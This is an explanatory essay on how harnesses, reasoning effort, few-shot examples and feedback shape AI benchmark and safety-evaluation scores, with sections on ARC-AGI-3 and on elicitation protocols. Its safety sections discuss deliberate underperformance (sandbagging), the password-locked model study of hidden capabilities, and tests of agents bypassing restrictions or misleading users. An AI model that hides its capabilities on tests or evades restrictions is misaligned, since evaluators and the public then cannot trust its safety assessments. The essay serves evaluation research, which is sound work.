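ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation that test how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the second version, ARC-AGI-2, as keeping the first version's format. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the system must apply the same rule to a new grid. The test has no zero-shot version in the usual sense, because the system needs these solved examples to find the rule.

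ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the examples with interaction. A model plays turn-based games without instructions and must discover the controls and the goal by acting. After each move it sees the new state of the game and which level it has reached, but it gets no comments on the move. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need, so it isn't simply the share of games solved.

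In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ mainly because they came from different harnesses. A harness is the program that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees and remembers. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's own developer. For Astra, it preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations instead of dropping them.

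| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each harness's headline score is the best of six, and the two scores come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the two harnesses' scores differ by 36 points. The average score in the Provider Adapter harness is 98.3%, so picking the best effort level added only 1.6 points to that average. The choice of effort level matters far more in the Standard harness.

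OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised long conversations, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI didn't publish separate scores for the two changes, so their individual effects are unknown.

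This may also explain why Astra's performance depends so much on reasoning effort in the Standard harness. A model that has to reconstruct its understanding at every move benefits from thinking longer each time. But Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort, which doesn't fit this explanation.

News coverage made the same mistake that readers of the MMLU table could make. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That improvement is still large, but 37 points smaller than the one in the headlines.

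These cases show that a setting can change a score by more than the usual gap between competing models, but none of them is a controlled test of examples against feedback. The two MMLU settings differ in the amount of reasoning and the number of samples, and neither includes feedback. Aider adds feedback and a second attempt together, and has no condition with solved examples. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 contain different tasks, so a difference between their scores can't be attributed to the change from examples to interaction. Astra's two harnesses present the same games but differ in how the model manages its memory.

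### One setting for all models or a setting for each

A fixed setting makes comparisons simple because every model gets the same material and no developer can gain an advantage by putting more work into its prompts. If the tester chooses the setting in advance, this also avoids the bias that comes from trying several settings and reporting the best score.

Another reason ARC Prize uses its Standard harness, The Decoder reports, is that it wants to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who built a system around it. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a familiar game with a custom, handmade harness and 0% in an unfamiliar game, so the harness evidently contained much of the solution.

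The same setting can help one model and hinder another. In the GSM8K experiments by Pushkin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's best score with human-written examples was 6 points above Mathstral's, but with the problem alone Mathstral led by more than 16 points. A tester who gave both models the same prompt would have reached opposite conclusions about which was better, depending on the prompt chosen.

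Pushkin and colleagues add that a poor standard setting makes new methods look better than they are. If a new technique brought Mathstral to 84%, it would seem to improve on the few-shot score by almost 10 points, although the model scores about as high with no technique at all.

They recommend giving models only the problem, but this would have disadvantaged Llama. "Let's think step by step" beat human-written examples for all three models, so it would have been a reasonable fixed setting for that group, but they could know this only by trying the alternatives.

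OpenAI argues that the test setting should match real use. It trains and deploys its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes this reasoning tests a setting that users of its products never encounter. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, since the settings it recommends raise its scores and run on its own interface. The argument is still sound for anyone who wants to know what those products can do.

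When a setting is tuned, the score depends on who does the tuning and how hard they try. A developer will usually tune its own model more carefully than a rival's. Tuning can also change what the score measures. Letting a model keep its own reasoning adds no information about the task, so the score still describes unaided performance, but a prompt that lists the rules of the game, or a harness with a strategy built in, supplies part of the answer.

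A reasonable compromise is to use the same tuning procedure for every model, rather than the same prompt. Each model gets the same number of trial runs on the same development problems, and the tester then scores its best setting on problems that weren't used to choose it. Publishing this score beside one from a fixed setting shows how much the tuning helped. ARC Prize now does something close to this by listing results from both harnesses under separate labels, although it doesn't equalise the work developers put into their own features.

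### A minimum disclosure list

PREP-Eval is the most detailed protocol available to check a disclosure list against. It divides an evaluation into six phases, from setting goals to the final report, and lists the tasks for each. Before collecting any data, the evaluators put their goals, design and analysis plan in a time-stamped repository, a step called pre-registration. In the final report, they explain where they departed from the plan.

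Pre-registration helps guard against best-setting bias. If the plan names the setting that will produce the headline score, readers can see whether the tester later switched to a more flattering one. Carro and colleagues allow such changes as long as the evaluators explain them. They also acknowledge that the protocol takes more work than ordinary reporting and is not suited to very short projects or routine tests with established methods.

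A shorter list is enough for a benchmark table or a model report. The last column shows whether PREP-Eval's task lists call for the same information.

| What to disclose | Why it matters | Does PREP-Eval ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, reasoning effort and token limits | Effort alone moved Astra from 17.5% to 62.7% | Yes, as version and configurations |
| Harness, tools and what the model remembers between steps | Memory accounts for most of the gap between Astra's two headline scores | Only as part of "configurations" |
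| Full prompt, including instructions on answer format | Unclear format instructions can make correct answers count as wrong | Yes, in an appendix |
| Examples: how many, who wrote them, how the tester chose and ordered them | The same examples can help one model and harm another | Not by name |
| Feedback: what it contains, who or what produced it, and whether that source had the correct answer | Feedback can give away part of the answer | Not by name |
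| Number of attempts, the rule for stopping and which answer counts | Extra attempts raise scores without any feedback | Not by name |
| Grader and rubric | A judge model and a test program make different mistakes | Yes |
| All settings tried, and the problems used to choose between them | Without this, nobody can estimate the bias in the best score | In part, through the plan and the changes to it |
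| Number of problems and runs, with error bars | Small tests produce large differences by chance | Uncertainty, yes; repeated runs only as a suggestion |
| Score in the plainest setting, before examples or feedback | It shows how much the help added | Only as a general comparison with baselines |

PREP-Eval omits the items that distinguish few-shot examples from feedback. A careful team would probably record them under configurations or prompts. But a team could follow the task lists without reporting that its model had two attempts, or that whoever wrote the feedback had seen the answer.

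Aider's entry for GPT-5 fits most of this into a single row. It gives the model and its reasoning effort, the software version, the edit format, the number of exercises, the cost, and the number solved before and after the model saw test results (117 and 198). It has no error bars. With 225 exercises, the standard error is about 3 points for the first-attempt score and 2 points for the final one, so the 1.3 points by which GPT-5 scored higher at high effort than at medium could easily be chance.

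## Choosing settings for safety evaluations

Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon, to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how low scores have supported the argument that a model is safe to release because it can't do dangerous things. This argument depends on the most a user could get out of the model rather than on its typical performance, because many people will try a released model in many ways, and one success may be enough to cause harm. Evaluators therefore try to estimate the best performance that the model's users could realistically obtain.

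A model's zero-shot score can fall far short of what it can achieve with better elicitation. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

How much a failed test proves depends on how often a capable model would fail it. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is as likely to have a capability as not. A model without the capability always fails the test, and a model with it fails with probability q. After a failure, the probability that the model has the capability is

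$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{fails}) = \frac{q}{1 + q}$$

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a capability before testing, and would always fail the test without it. If a model with the capability would fail a zero-shot test 40% of the time, a failure leaves a 29% chance that the model has the capability. If it would fail a more thorough test only 5% of the time, a failure on that test leaves about a 5% chance.

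Adding a second setting helps only if capable models fail in it for different reasons. Suppose a capable model fails 40% of the time zero-shot and 30% of the time few-shot. If the failures were independent, it would fail both tests 12% of the time, and a model with a 50% prior chance of being capable would still have an 11% chance after failing both. But a model that refuses to discuss the subject will probably refuse in both settings, so the second failure adds little evidence that it lacks the capability.

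In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute asks developers for a version of the model without harmlessness training, the ability to switch off safeguards, and access to fine-tuning, partly because models may refuse test questions. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to deal with. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's view that models could temporarily do worse on dangerous-capability tests, either on instruction or by their own choice. Solved examples might not help with such a model, because it can already recognize a good answer.

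### When the evaluator supplies the capability

An evaluator who tries hard to avoid underestimating a model can end up overestimating it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. In the paper's example, a prompt that asks a model to translate French words like a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not.

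Oracle feedback, which comes from a grader who knows the answer, can reveal that answer piece by piece. Suppose a test asks which of a program's functions contains a security flaw. The model names the wrong one, the grader tells it to look at how the program handles dates, and the model then finds the flaw. This shows that the model can recognise a flaw in a small piece of code, but only after the grader has narrowed the search. An attacker without that grader would still have to search the whole program.

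Overestimating a model's capabilities can also lead a developer to withhold a useful model or add safeguards that block legitimate work. A test that every model passes with enough help also can't show which model first became dangerous.

Oracle feedback is still a reasonable screening test for ruling out a capability. If a model keeps failing after a grader with the answer has corrected it several times, a user with less help will probably fail as well. A high score with oracle feedback is much weaker evidence that the model has the capability, because the grader may have supplied what the model lacked. Graded feedback lowered some models' scores in EvaLearn, so the evaluator should also test the model without feedback and use the higher result.

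### Matching the setting to the user

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a paper by practitioners, starts from threat modelling, which means working out who might cause harm and how, and then connects that analysis to the design of the test. The AI Security Institute adds that malicious users differ in their expertise, their technical ability to elicit performance, and the computing power they can afford. The choice between examples and feedback depends most on what the user can check.

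Few-shot prompting fits a user who has a folder of solved problems from a specialist field but can't tell whether a new answer is right. The evaluator can also optimise the prompt, because the user could do the same by setting aside some of the solved problems and testing which examples lead the model to solve them. On new problems, however, the evaluator shouldn't tell the model whether its answer is right or let it retry wrong answers.

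The scoring rule has to match as well. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a new problem 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. With ten attempts, pass@10 is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$$

There is about a 97% chance that at least one of the ten answers is right, but a user without a grader can't tell which one. The most common of the ten would be right only about 35% of the time, little better than the 30% for a single answer. With more attempts, accuracy falls, to about 11% with 100, because the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. Reporting 97% would therefore overstate how often this user gets the right answer.

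Some users can run tests but have no solutions, such as an attacker with a private copy of the software they want to break into. The attacker can see whether an attack works and gets an error message when it doesn't. To match this situation, the evaluation should start without solved examples, give the model the tools the attacker would have, return the raw output after each attempt, and stop when an attack succeeds. It should not include an expert's critique or hints from an answer key.

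This attacker could realistically make many attempts. If each attempt has only a 2% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The online checklist *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends allowing many attempts when they are relevant to the threat, and gives coding as an example. After the first success, the attacker can also include the verified solution in later prompts, so a longer evaluation should allow this too.

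The tests have to be ones the attacker could run. Tests that check for things the attacker couldn't observe amount to oracle feedback. The time and effort each test takes also matter, because an attacker can run a program 100 times in an afternoon, but someone who must carry out a laboratory procedure to check each answer may manage only a few attempts.

| What the user has | Fitting setting | Fitting score |
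|---|---|---|
| Solved examples, but no way to check new answers | Few-shot prompt, tuned on solved problems set aside for this; no verdicts on new ones | One answer per problem, or the most common of several |
| Tests, but no solutions | No examples at first; retries with the output of the tests | Share of tasks solved within the attempts the user can afford |
| Expert knowledge | Feedback from an expert who hasn't seen the answer | Result of expert and model together, beside the expert's result with ordinary tools |
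| Solved examples or tests, and the means to train the model | Fine-tuning on whichever of these the user has | Score of the trained model on new tasks |

The AI Security Institute suggests that evaluators concerned about inexperienced users could take prompts directly from recorded conversations with such users. This makes the test realistic for someone working alone. But an inexperienced user can also copy a good prompt that an expert has posted online, so a test based only on amateurs' own prompts could miss much of the risk after a public release.

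### Training on demonstrations and training on rewards

The last row of the table matters because training, unlike prompting, changes a model's weights. A model may ignore examples in its prompt, or may have learned to perform badly despite them, but training can change that behaviour.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well training recovers a capability that is known to be present. Like Hofstätter and colleagues, they hid the capability behind a password. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to imitate a much weaker model whenever the password was missing, then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. The tasks were programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

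On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration (a solved problem) often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been in the weights. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because its answers are single letters, which carry much less information than complete solutions.

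The MMLU prompts also show how a few-shot test can miss a capability. They already contained one correctly answered question, but Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the models to do badly despite it. That example didn't reveal the hidden capability, whereas training on hundreds of examples brought it back, although the difference in the number of examples makes the comparison unequal.

Training on one kind of problem often recovered performance on others. In mathematics, training on demonstrations from one topic or difficulty level worked as well as training on a sample from all of them. This is encouraging for evaluators, who may have good solutions to harmless problems but not to dangerous ones. However, training worked less well when the problems came from a field in which the model had never hidden its ability.

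The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Models trained on solutions from Llama-7B, which were often wrong, did better than Llama-7B but worse than they could with the password, no matter how many solutions were used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens some real evaluations. Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, so a low score could reflect the earlier model's limits.

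If nobody can write good demonstrations but somebody can recognise a correct answer, the evaluator can train on rewards instead. In one method Greenblatt and colleagues used, the model answered 640 problems, a grader marked the answers right or wrong, and the model trained on the best 64. They repeated this 50 times, which required 32,000 graded answers.

Training on feedback about the model's earlier attempts recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code criticism, but less reliably than good demonstrations did. It did worse in mathematics, where the model had been imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solved a problem. If 10% of the answers are right, each round of 640 produces about 64 correct ones to train on. At 0.1%, about half of the rounds produce none, and the model trains on randomly chosen wrong answers. Adding demonstrations of middling quality often got the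 model to a high score in fewer steps.

Of the two users above, the one with a folder of solutions can train a model on demonstrations, and the one with a set of tests can train it on rewards. Good demonstrations may not exist for a capability beyond that of any human expert, so evaluators would have to rely on training with rewards, which is less dependable.

These results come from small models that hid their abilities in a simple and artificial way. In a toy version, models that had never shown the ability without the password, even early in training, needed two to four times as many demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that real models might never produce the hidden behaviour by chance, in which case rewards would have nothing to reinforce.

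### The AI Security Institute's protocol

An evaluator has to try many prompts and tools to reach an upper estimate of a model's performance, which creates the best-setting bias and makes it easy to tune a prompt to the test. The AI Security Institute's protocol is a checklist for experimental design, elicitation, and sharing results that is meant to control these problems.

Evaluators first choose a baseline. A test of worked examples could use the same model with clear instructions and no examples, while a test of feedback should use the same number of attempts without feedback. Evaluators also choose how to analyze the results. They might compare two settings task by task, which removes some of the noise from differences in task difficulty.

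The next step is a pilot study. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. Its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), refers evaluators to the institute's protocol for a way to divide the tasks. Evaluators use two to five tasks as an exploratory set, experimenting on them by hand and reading the model's answers. They would then notice a glaring failure, such as a tool that doesn't start or an answer in a format the grader can't read.

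The evaluators then work on prompts and scaffolds (software that runs a model through a series of steps). Under the protocol, they should make sure the model uses its tools properly and try every prompting technique that could help, including chain-of-thought reasoning. They do this on a tuning set, which the International Network suggests should typically contain 70 to 80% of the tasks.

The final score comes from the remaining 20 to 30%, which the evaluators must not look at during tuning. Any solved examples in the prompt must come from the other two sets. Under the protocol, evaluators should also watch for differences between the tuning tasks and the final test tasks. For example, if the tuning tasks are all easy, a prompt that works well on them may fail on harder ones.

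When a test is small, these proportions leave few tasks for the final score. A set of 200 tasks might provide 5 for exploration, 145 for tuning and 50 for evaluation. If the model fails all 50, its true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%, since a model with that rate would have a 5% chance of failing every task. That rate is a safety concern because a user who can check results can keep trying until the model succeeds. The International Network notes that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that a large test needs a smaller share for tuning.

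Finally, the institute's researchers report their results in a consistent format and include techniques that didn't work. When a model scores low, a long record of failed techniques suggests that q in the formula above, the probability that a capable model would fail, is small.

The institute also writes down its elicitation plan before it gets access to a model. The plan covers how researchers will tune prompts and tools, but not the final prompts, since those depend on how the model responds.

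The protocol provides no way to tell when elicitation is complete. The AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats some of its advice as evolving norms. Its summary lists techniques such as giving the model tools, choosing the best of several candidate answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other, but it doesn't list solved examples or feedback from a grader. Choosing the best answer requires someone who can tell which one is best.

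Limited time can also cause evaluators to miss capabilities. After its first year, the AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing, from automated tests that take a few days to expert studies that take weeks. Surprising or concerning results in one tier led to testing in the next, so a capability that the quick tests missed would never reach the tier with more thorough elicitation. The institute recognised this, and said it was an open question how well the cheaper tests predict the results of the expensive ones.

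### What official guidance asks for

The International Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which calls elicitation "performance optimisation". The Network advises evaluators to grade every model's answers in the same way. It lets them vary the prompt between models when they want to know what each model can do, but advises them to keep it fixed when they want to compare how a particular prompt works. It also advises them to record every change to a setting, the reason for it, and its effect.

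Under this advice, a test can use either examples or feedback, as long as the choice fits the test's purpose. The advice covers automated tests of capabilities, but not expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand, or studies of how much a model helps people. It also covers agents only to a limited extent, so it leaves out many of the evaluations with the richest feedback.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. All three requirements are relevant to the choice of setting.

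A test has internal validity if it supports the conclusion the evaluator draws from it. A high score may not support that conclusion if a grader gave the model hints. A test has external validity if its results carry over to conditions outside the test, so the model should get the kind of help its users would have. Reproducibility requires a record of the examples, feedback and stopping rule.

External validity is the hardest kind to demonstrate. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of human control over AI, says it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested.

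### Expert feedback in a developer's tests

A safety evaluation can have people work with the model, as Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 did. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's capabilities and risks. Expert teams used Mythos on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos.

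Experts can give a model feedback by spotting mistakes, rejecting bad ideas and asking again. Testing with expert feedback suits a threat model with a skilled, well-resourced team. It would overstate what a novice could achieve, especially with Mythos, which the system card describes as making subtle but pervasive errors of judgement, such as overestimating how new an idea is. A novice would probably miss such errors, which an expert might catch.

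The figures are also estimates by graders and participants, not measurements of how long similar teams took without the model. The increase from 8.4 to 15 days could partly reflect differences between the teams. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold. The blogger agrees but objects that it isn't clear what result would have crossed the threshold. The AI Security Institute says it aims to define such results before testing.

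### Tests of what a model tends to do

Many safety evaluations measure how a model tends to behave, so an upper estimate of its ability is the wrong target. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of specific capabilities. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests in the GPT-6.2 system cards of whether agents bypass restrictions or mislead users.

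In safety evaluations, solved examples or corrections can change the behaviour the evaluator wants to observe. A prompt that shows three polite refusals of dangerous requests would make a fourth refusal more likely, and the evaluator would learn little about what the model does without those examples. The setting should resemble ordinary use, including the pressure a determined user might apply.

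Anthropic's advice partly addresses settings. According to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company warns that results can change with the order of the answer options or a switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. It also recommends testing longer conversations, because people can extract harmful information by escalating gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may give a harmful answer by the fifth. The user decides what to try next based on each reply, so in this kind of test the user learns from feedback.
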